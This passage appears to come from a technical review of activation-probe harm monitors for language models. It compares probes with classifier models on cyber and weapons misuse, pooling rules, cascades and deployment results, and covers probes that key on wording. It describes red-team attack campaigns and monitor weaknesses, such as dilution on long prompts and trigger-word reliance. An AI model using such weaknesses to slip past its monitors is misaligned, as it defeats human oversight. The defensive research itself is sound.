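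The probe flagged 21.0% of chunks labeled harmless in conversations that also contained harm, but only 0.80% of chunks in completely harmless conversations. Some of these apparent false alerts may be correct, because many of the flagged chunks that the researchers inspected seemed to contain harmful content despite their harmless labels.

With the same thresholds, the probe flagged about 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions (0.56%) in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. Kimi K3 flagged one, but it scored whole sessions with a separate threshold, while the probe scored every token. The probe's rate was far below 5.44% because ordinary coding is much easier to recognise as harmless than the cyber conversations in the main test.

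The probe also detected most successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts against Beam, or 8.27%. The probe flagged all but 87 of these successes by the end of the response, which would reduce the success rate to 0.56%. It flagged 1,171 before Beam started its answer. But Shade had no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

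When the probe had its own GPU, it reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once. When it shared one of Beam's GPUs, the reduction grew to 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### How fair was the comparison?

For the headline comparison, 93.1% against 72.7%, the researchers matched false-positive rates for conversations, not for chunks. At the resulting thresholds, the probe flagged 50% more harmless chunks than Kimi K3. However, the partial AUROC, which covers the same false-positive rates for both, was 0.884 for the probe and 0.781 for Kimi K3. These values correspond to average recall of 78% and 58%, so the probe still leads by about 20 points.

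At the 5% setting, the probe's lead was much smaller for whole conversations (94.1% against 92.6%), so its main advantage was in locating harm within a conversation. Its lead on whole conversations was larger (80.2% against 64.9%) with a stricter threshold, aimed at flagging 1% of harmless conversations.

A more serious problem is that the same pipeline produced the labels for training and testing. The classifiers had the cyber policy in their prompts, but only the probe was trained on a million examples of how the judge applied it. Suppose 10% of the chunks the judge marks as harmful are actually harmless. A classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have a measured recall of 90%, while a probe that had learned the judge's mistakes could reach 100%.

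The classifiers were also general-purpose models that made one call per chunk, with little reasoning, while the judge made several calls for each label. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can outperform a single-call classifier without being better than the process that labelled its training data.

Leaving out ambiguous chunks can hardly have raised the scores, because only 99 of about 117,000 test chunks had no label. But the boundary between legitimate and malicious security work is often unclear, and the pipeline still gave a definite label to more than 99.9% of chunks. Many difficult dual-use cases therefore probably received a label that experts would dispute.

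CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, provides a test with labels from another source. Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests:

| Monitor | AUROC | AUROC up to 10% false positives | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 75.5% | 2.93% |
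| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 76.7% | 3.33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 74.8% | 2.27% |

The last two columns use the 5% thresholds from the main test. The probe had the highest overall AUROC, but all three classifiers did better at low false-positive rates, where a monitor has to operate. DeepSeek caught the fewest harmful chunks in the main test but was the best here. The new labels may explain part of this reversal, but the requests were also isolated prompts rather than parts of long conversations, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

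The source of the training data clearly affected the probe's performance. A probe trained only on conversations from the researchers' red-teaming system had a partial AUROC of 0.698 on chunks from deployment and vendor conversations. Training on a similar number of chunks from all the sources raised it to 0.836.

The comparisons between probes are fairer because every probe had the same chunk labels. The recurrent probe's partial AUROC for chunks was 0.884, compared with 0.835 for a small neural network that scored each token separately and 0.786 for a probe with attention pooling. This is good evidence that the recurrent memory helps locate harm in long conversations.

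The study also shows that a low-compute probe trained for one kind of misuse can locate it better than a large general-purpose model called once per chunk. It doesn't show that hidden states are better than text for this task, because the researchers didn't train a text classifier on the million labelled chunks.

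## From token scores to a decision to flag

A harm probe can score every token, but a monitoring system needs one score per request or response to compare with its threshold. A pooling rule combines the token scores into that single score. For very long prompts, the choice of rule can determine whether a probe catches nearly every harmful request or almost none.

### Five pooling rules

Let s_t be the probe's logit for token t in a text of n tokens. The main rules are:

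mean: (1/n) · Σ s_t

attention: Σ a_t · s_t, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_j)

maximum: the highest s_t

moving average: the highest m_t, where m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_{t−1} and m_0 = 0

rolling window: the highest average of w neighbouring scores, (s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) / w

The mean and attention rules work as they did in the forecasting probes, except that they combine scores instead of hidden states. The vector q is again learned. In the moving average, α controls how quickly the weight on older tokens shrinks. Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5, so the newest token gets a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. Their rolling window covers 10 tokens, and the one in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) covers 16.

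A probe that monitors a response has to update its score as the model writes. The mean, the maximum and the moving average need only one or two stored numbers, and a rolling window needs the last w scores. Attention pooling can also be updated one token at a time, even though each new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues keep running totals of exp(q·h_t)·s_t and exp(q·h_t), add each new token's terms to them, and divide the first total by the second.

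Makelov, Xu and colleagues at OpenAI described their harm probes in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026). According to Alfano and colleagues, these probes use attention pooling with a decay and learn from one label per turn. A decay normally makes older tokens count for less.

### Ten harmful tokens among 10,000

Suppose a probe gives each harmless token a logit of −2 and each harmful token a logit of 4. A prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row, and the rest is harmless. Another prompt is entirely harmless, but one stray token scores 5. For attention pooling, suppose q·h is higher by 5 for the harmful tokens and the stray one, which gives each of them e^5, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. The pooled scores are:

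| Pooling rule | Ten harmful tokens among 100 | Ten harmful tokens among 10,000 | One stray token among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.40 | −1.994 | −1.999 |
| Attention | 3.66 | −1.22 | −1.90 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1.50 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 4 | 4 | −1.30 |

The harmful tokens raise the long prompt's mean score by only 0.006 compared with a prompt that has none, and ordinary differences between prompts would be far larger. Attention pooling works well on 100 tokens, where the harmful ones get 94% of the total weight. Among 10,000 tokens they get only 13%, because the many harmless tokens each still get a little weight. A developer who tests attention pooling only on short prompts won't see this problem.

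The maximum score reflects the harmful tokens at any prompt length, but it is even higher for the harmless prompt, so any threshold that flags the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. Stray high scores also become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing at least one, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

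A moving average dampens the stray score, and a rolling window nearly removes it. But a rolling window works less well when harmful tokens are spread out. If the ten harmful tokens were 50 tokens apart, no window would contain more than one, and the highest window score would be −1.4. A language model combines information across tokens as it computes its hidden states, so a later token's score can reflect earlier text, which makes this weakness less serious.

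### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, including 41 multi-turn attacks but no long prompts. They then tested the probes on nine collections that differed from the training data:

- Ordinary traffic came in a short and a long version. The short prompts were all about coding and came from a different Google product than the training traffic. The long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it public code.
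- Hard negatives were harmless cybersecurity requests, either short or spread over several turns.
- Attacks were short, long or multi-turn, and there were also collections of known jailbreaks and of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded.

The researchers set each probe's threshold on validation data that contained only short attacks and short prompts unrelated to coding. A probe therefore had to handle long prompts with a threshold chosen on short ones.

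To compare methods on a single number, the researchers took a weighted average of the nine error rates:

weighted error = Σ (w_i · e_i) / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the share of harmless prompts flagged or of attacks missed in collection i. The weight is 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives, which are harmless questions that resemble attacks. Flagging one more percentage point of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as missing ten more percentage points of the attacks in one collection. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they could accept occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

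| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Maximum probe | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
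| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The results follow the pattern of the worked example. The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. The moving-average and maximum probes caught almost all the long attacks but flagged many long harmless prompts. A larger maximum probe flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

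The probe that the researchers selected combines attention with a rolling window. A small neural network first transforms each hidden state. The probe then computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens,

window score = Σ a_j · v_j / Σ a_j, summed over the ten tokens

where v_j is the token's score and a_j its attention weight. The highest window score becomes the score for the prompt. Tokens outside a window can't dilute the score inside it, and a single stray token has to outweigh its neighbours. By default the probe has ten such sets of weights, called heads.

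The fall in miss rate from 99.13% to 3.03% is far too large to be chance, since the reported percentages match 229 and 7 misses out of 231 long attacks. Differences of one or two points between the better probes are much less reliable. The moving-average probe's 1.73% would mean only three fewer misses than the selected probe's 3.03%.

Even with a better pooling rule, the selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of reworded ones, about twice the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash (13.51% and 20.65%). It missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did (2.41% compared with 8.74%).

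### How much the weights matter

The published totals don't quite match the stated weights. The nine error rates give the published 6.18%, 2.64% and 2.04%, to within rounding, if each of the five attack collections has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the weighted error would be about 12.3% for the mean linear probe, 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The three rank in the same order either way, but the totals are meaningful only as comparisons within the study.

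Whether the selected probe or Flash has the lower weighted error depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the analysis, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a stated weight of 1 instead of 5, and the probe's weighted error was 0.88%, lower than Flash's 1.32%. The probe's threshold was set higher to suit those weights, so it flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%. Flash gave a yes-or-no answer to a fixed prompt, so it had no threshold to adjust. Eight other prompts for the language model reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

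The weighted errors are therefore weak evidence about whether the probe or the language model is more accurate. The evidence that the probe costs less is much stronger, since Kramár and colleagues estimate its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's.

### A hundred seeds and wide error bars

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times with different random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the median improvement was 0.3 points. Changing the probe's design had a much larger effect. With typical seeds, the error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

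Selecting seeds on validation data is of limited use here because the validation data contained no long prompts. One variant, which used the maximum only at test time, had a weighted error of 7.6% with a typical seed and 4.5% with the selected one. The best of its 100 seeds reached 2.2%, but identifying that seed would have required the test data.

To measure how much luck was involved, the researchers repeatedly simulated drawing 100 seeds and choosing the best one. The selected design beat both linear probes in every simulation and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat a design found by AlphaEvolve in only 51%. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best.

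The study's 95% error bars are wide. A probe's bar covers the results that another 100 seeds might have given, while Flash's covers the chance variation from a limited number of test prompts. Neither includes the other source of error, so we can't tell from overlapping bars whether 2.64% is really worse than 2.04%. The researchers also chose which probe to highlight after comparing test results, which slightly favours that probe.

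### Why not train on long prompts?

The attention probe trained on long prompts had a weighted error of 2.38%, so attention pooling can handle long inputs if the training data include them. However, training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute.

The main difficulty is storing and moving the hidden states. If each hidden state has 5,000 two-byte numbers, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit all the long prompts in their processors' memory, so they built a system that kept loading new batches during training. With short prompts, they could load everything once and try new designs quickly.

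The AlphaEvolve search of about 2,500 probe designs was practical because probes take little compute to train. The best design, which keeps both the highest and lowest value of each learned feature across the prompt, had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search used some long prompts to score its candidates, although it didn't train the probes on them, so its success isn't purely generalisation from short prompts to long ones.

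### Shorter texts favour other rules

Attention pooling often works well when the training and test texts are alike. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemma 2 9B with public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, and found a median AUROC of 0.983 for an attention probe and 0.979 for a rolling-window one. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compared four harm probe designs, including mean pooling, and learned attention was again the strongest.

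*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) tested probes that learn how much weight to give tokens and layers. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, direct pooling reached an F1 score of 73.5%. The probes with learned weights scored higher, and the ranking was the same for three language models.

Learned weights can also make a probe perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that work on several language models by representing each hidden state by its angles to a set of reference examples. With these inputs, attention pooling was consistently worse than the mean. Giving harmful and harmless examples equal weight in training helped considerably, but attention pooling still did substantially worse on longer responses in one test. With ordinary hidden states, attention pooling and the mean performed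 about equally well.

A developer can choose a pooling rule by testing it on texts as long as those the probe will process in use, including long harmless ones, but not from a general ranking. In the Iris Cyber Probe experiments, for instance, a probe with attention pooling flagged 1.62% of ordinary coding sessions, and the recurrent probe flagged 0.56%.

### Training a probe to wait for the harm

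A monitor of responses has an additional problem, because it must decide whether to stop the model before the response is complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe combines the hidden states from every layer:

z_t = w_1·h_t(1) + w_2·h_t(2) + … + w_L·h_t(L) + b

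Here h_t(1) is the hidden state of token t at layer 1, and L is the number of layers. During training, the researchers replaced each logit with the average of the last 16, so that one token with an unusually high score could not mark a whole exchange as harmful. In the earlier example, a single logit of 5 among logits of −2 would become −1.56. When monitoring actual responses, the probe instead uses a moving average, which requires storing only one number.

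Each training label covers a whole exchange, so identical text can receive different labels. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question about chemistry, and only one later becomes harmful. The opening is labeled 1 in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. If every token counts equally, the probe does best by giving the opening a score of 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

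Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

loss = Σ c_t · CE(y, z̄_t), where c_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_j / τ)

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged logit, y is the label of the exchange, and CE is the cross-entropy penalty. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when τ is very large, all tokens count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

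Here are the penalties for imaginary exchanges with three tokens each:

| Label of the exchange | Averaged logits | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −4, −4, 4 | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmful | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | −4, −4, 4 | 1.35 | 4.02 |

In the top row, the probe scores the opening as harmless and gives a high score only at the end. Equal weights produce a large penalty for the opening. Softmax weights nearly remove that penalty, because the two opening tokens together get less than 0.1% of the weight. Low scores throughout would still incur the full penalty, because the weights would then be equal. In the bottom row, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This suits a monitor that blocks everything after its first alert, because one false alarm is enough to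 ruin a harmless response.

The weights have to increase with how harmful the probe rates each token. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their logits, which measures the probe's confidence in either direction, would give the −4s in the top row as much weight as the 4 and bring back the conflict.

Smoothing and the softmax weights each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. A 16-token window was better than much shorter or much longer ones. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers was consistently worse. Kramár and colleagues used only one layer for Gemini, so their results may understate what a probe can do.

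The Anthropic experiments provide little evidence about the dilution that affected the Gemini probes, because the researchers cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. The long harmless prompts for Gemini averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

### Against fine-tuned classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe with two language model classifiers that they had fine-tuned for the same task. One was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of its size. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The test attacks were about 7,000 exchanges from people who had been hired to break earlier safeguards and had not contributed to the training data.

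The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one. This is a demanding comparison because the classifiers were trained for the task, not just prompted. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve it.

However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the classifiers did. The researchers matched false-positive rates on WildChat, which is mostly everyday conversation, so the rates may differ for chemists or biology students. A probe that reacted partly to scientific subject matter would catch more weapons-related attacks but also flag more legitimate science. If the researchers had set the thresholds on harmless science requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold relative to the classifiers and would probably have missed more attacks.

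As in the equal-cost comparison, the attackers were not trying to beat the probe itself.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes only some cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

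Such a cascade can make fewer errors than the language model alone. Suppose the probe and the language model make these numbers of errors on 1,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Probe errors | Language model errors |
|---|---|---|
| 920 with very high or very low probe scores | 10 | 15 |
| 80 with scores in between | 30 | 12 |

The probe alone makes 40 errors and the language model alone makes 27. The cascade uses the probe for the 920 prompts on which it is confident and the language model for the other 80, so it makes 22 errors and calls the language model for only 8% of prompts. The cascade makes fewer errors than the language model alone only if the probe is more accurate than the language model on the prompts where the probe is confident. If the language model is more accurate on those prompts too, the cascade saves money but loses some accuracy.

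To find good thresholds for each budget, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from the top and bottom of its score range, taking from whichever end adds less error per call saved. A prompt in the middle goes to the probe only when the budget is nearly used up.

For Gemini, the best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. The researchers report that it sent 8% of prompts to Flash in their main results, but about 3% in an appendix. They also report a cascade that did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Pairing the probe with Flash worked better at every budget than pairing it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

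These gains are uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap. The researchers also chose the best setting by trying a range of thresholds on the test data, which makes the lowest error look slightly better than it would on new prompts. They argue that adjusting a single quantity this way is not a serious problem.

A score near the threshold shows that the probe is uncertain, but the language model may be no better on that prompt. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* therefore trains another probe to predict how much the decision would improve if the system passed the prompt to the language model. The system can then use its budget on prompts where this is likely to help. Attention pooling for both probes gave the best results, or close to them, at most of the budgets tested.

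Anthropic's cascade has only one threshold at its first stage, so the probe can escalate an exchange but not refuse it. This allows a low threshold, because a false alarm by the probe costs some computation and doesn't interrupt the user. But an attack that the probe misses gets through, however good the classifier behind it is:

share of attacks caught = share escalated × share of escalated attacks refused

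If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the system then refuses 97% of those, it catches about 95%.

### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Once an exchange has been escalated, the Anthropic system doesn't discard the probe's score. It averages the logits of the probe and the classifier:

z_final = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier

Averaging helps when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's scores for attacks follow a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations above the threshold. Each monitor then misses 2.3% of attacks. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the spread of the averaged score is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of a single score. With the threshold unchanged, the share of missed attacks is:

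| Correlation between errors | Attacks missed by the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Averaging also narrows the spread of scores for harmless requests, so the developer can lower the threshold without raising the false-positive rate, which further reduces the share of missed attacks.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. As the argument predicts, combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly, even though the smaller one needs far more computation than the probe.

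The researchers tuned α for each pair on the test set, choosing the value that let through the fewest attacks. This makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier, because α = 0.5, which needs no tuning, worked nearly as well. All the pairs were tuned the same way, so the bias is also unlikely to explain why pairing with the probe worked better.

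On the same test data, a cascade that averaged the two scores for escalated exchanges missed fewer attacks than the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation.

### What happened in deployment

The final Anthropic system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with α = 0.55. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The classifier ran on about one exchange in 18, a smaller saving than the factor of 100 on the test data.

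The study compares this system with three earlier ones. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is a method of attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
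| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The system with the probe needs about an eighth as much computation as the cascade of two classifiers and less than a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

The evidence that probes reduce refusals is much weaker. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is measured against published figures for an older system. The researchers' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two other systems without a probe both refused less than the one with a probe. The systems protected different Claude models at different times, so small differences in refusals may have other causes.

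The last system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, after more than 1,700 hours of attacks. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, that many attempts would be expected to reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, the chance would still be about 12%. The researchers had also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The results are good evidence that adding the probe greatly reduced the computation the safeguards needed without making them obviously weaker, but not that it made them stronger.

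## When harm probes learn wording instead of harm

A harm probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their wording alone. If every harmful example in its training data starts with "Write a tutorial on how to" and no harmless one does, that phrase is enough for a perfect score on similar test data. A probe that relied on it would flag a request for a tutorial on baking bread and miss a harmful request with a different opening. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that harm probes generally work this way.

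### From 99% to almost nothing

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, trained on the last token's hidden state in the last layer. For each probe, they combined up to 500 prompts from one harmful collection with up to 500 from one harmless collection, and held out a fifth for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

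They then tested probes on collections missing from the training data. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Here are the ranges across the seven models:

| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
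|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

The fall is much steeper than most of those for uncertainty probes on new questions. Wang and colleagues combine it with four other findings:

1. A probe that detected harm would keep working on new harmful prompts, but these probes didn't.
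2. Simple word statistics do nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.
3. The probes flag harmless prompts that keep the sentence form of harmful ones.
4. They stop flagging those prompts when the sentence form changes.
5. They flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

They conclude that the probes respond to sentence patterns and trigger words rather than to harm.

### A lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

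HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is recall at one threshold. Recall can collapse even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose the logits of new harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmless prompts have the same spread but mean −5. With the threshold at 0, the probe catches only 2.3% of the harmful prompts, but its AUROC is 0.98, and a lower threshold would fix the problem. If the harmless logits also had mean −2, recall would still be 2.3%, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would separate the two groups.

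Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, but their figures limit what it could have been. If a probe flags a share f of harmless prompts and catches a share t of harmful ones, every flagged harmless prompt outranks every missed harmful one, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval with the larger Gemma model, the false positive rate f was 20.8% on Dolly and the true positive rate t was 16.5% on HarmBench, so the AUROC between the two was at most 0.83. For the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions with the largest Llama model, the AUROC could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.95.

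A misplaced threshold can't fully explain the collapse, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. These probes therefore lost some of their ability to rank prompts by harm, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the collapse this explains.

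### What word counts can show

The word statistics came from naive Bayes, a classifier that scores each word or short sequence of words by how much more often it appears in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, then adds up the scores. With sequences of one to three words, its accuracy on familiar data was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%.

This result shows that the collections are easy to tell apart, but not that the probes use words to do it, because two classifiers can get the same easy cases right for different reasons. Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes only on familiar data, where almost any method would do well. Running it on HarmBench and AdvBench too would be a better test, because if the probes rely on the same words as naive Bayes, both should fail on roughly the same prompts.

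### Rewriting the prompts

The experiments with rewritten prompts are more direct. The researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions. These are the shares that the probes flagged, after training on the original harmful collection and Alpaca:

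| Model and collection | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | about 99% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | about 99% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | about 99% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | about 99% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, AdvBench | about 99% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, HarmBench | about 99% | 63.5% | 0% |

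The first column of results is overall accuracy on the original data, which includes some harmless prompts. Across all the rewritten collections, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions that kept the original form.

This is good evidence that these probes responded strongly to something other than harm, but the rewrites are a flawed test. GPT-4o was prompted to choose words that looked or sounded like the originals, which produced odd phrases such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the tested prompts also seem to be rewrites of prompts from the training data, and a probe that had memorised an original could easily flag its near-copy. MaliciousInstruct, one of the collections, has only 100 prompts, so a held-out fifth would contain 20 and every percentage would be a multiple of 5, but the published figures include 11% and 17%.

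The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence. The earlier tests showed that probes of this kind label most unfamiliar text harmless, including text that is harmful. Paraphrasing makes a prompt less familiar, so a "harmless" label is what we would expect whatever the probe had learned. The missing control is a paraphrase of the harmful originals, as these imaginary logits illustrate:

| | Original form | Paraphrased |
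|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | −1 |
| Harmless | 1.5 | −3 |

With a threshold of 0, this probe reproduces the published pattern by flagging the harmful original and the harmless version in the same form, but not the harmless paraphrase. In both forms, however, the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one. Removing the harm lowers the logit by 1.75 on average, and changing the form lowers it by 4.25, so the probe responds to harm but more strongly to form. Wang and colleagues' results are equally consistent with this probe and with one that ignores harm completely.

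They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that the harmless rewrites were close to the harmful originals. Such a plot shows only the directions along which the hidden states vary most, so it could miss a signal of harm that lies along another direction.

To test the effect of alarming words, the researchers used the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40–80% of them, far too many for a usable monitor. The paper reports this result in one sentence, with no breakdown by model or training data. XSTest also includes contrasting harmful prompts, and scores for those would have shown whether the probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

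### How much depends on the setup?

The failure doesn't depend much on the layer. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training data, recall on AdvBench was 23–33% using the first layer, 32–46% using a middle layer and 34–43% using the last. Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network also made little difference, but Wang and colleagues tried this only on Gemma 3 4B and only with rewritten prompts. Models without chat or safety training gave similar results to those with it. Two of the three models without it did slightly better, although the paper describes the models with it as marginally ahead.

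The training data are a more serious limitation. In every test on unseen collections, the probe was trained on at most 800 prompts, with Alpaca as the only harmless source and a single harmful source. Nothing in this training makes the probe learn harm rather than some other difference between the two sources.

Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions may have learned sentence form instead of harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, Alpaca mostly of instructions, and AdvBench of commands such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". A probe could do well in training by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless, but it would then miss nearly all of AdvBench. This would also explain why, for every model, recall was lower after training on ForbiddenQuestions than after training on BeaverTailsEval.

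But question form can't explain all of these results. Dolly contains plain questions such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?", and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 11% of Dolly. AdvBench and Alpaca both contain commands, yet in the rewriting experiment with these two datasets, the probes still flagged about three quarters of the harmless rewrites. Wang and colleagues could have tested the question-form explanation by adding their two collections of harmless questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, to the training data, but they report no such experiment.

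### Broader training data

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave probes far more varied examples. The study, from the security company Zenity, combined 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in emails, and ordinary chat. Fomin trained a linear probe on all the collections but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at each classifier's default threshold, next to those of Wang and colleagues for the same model:

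| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All Fomin's collections except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

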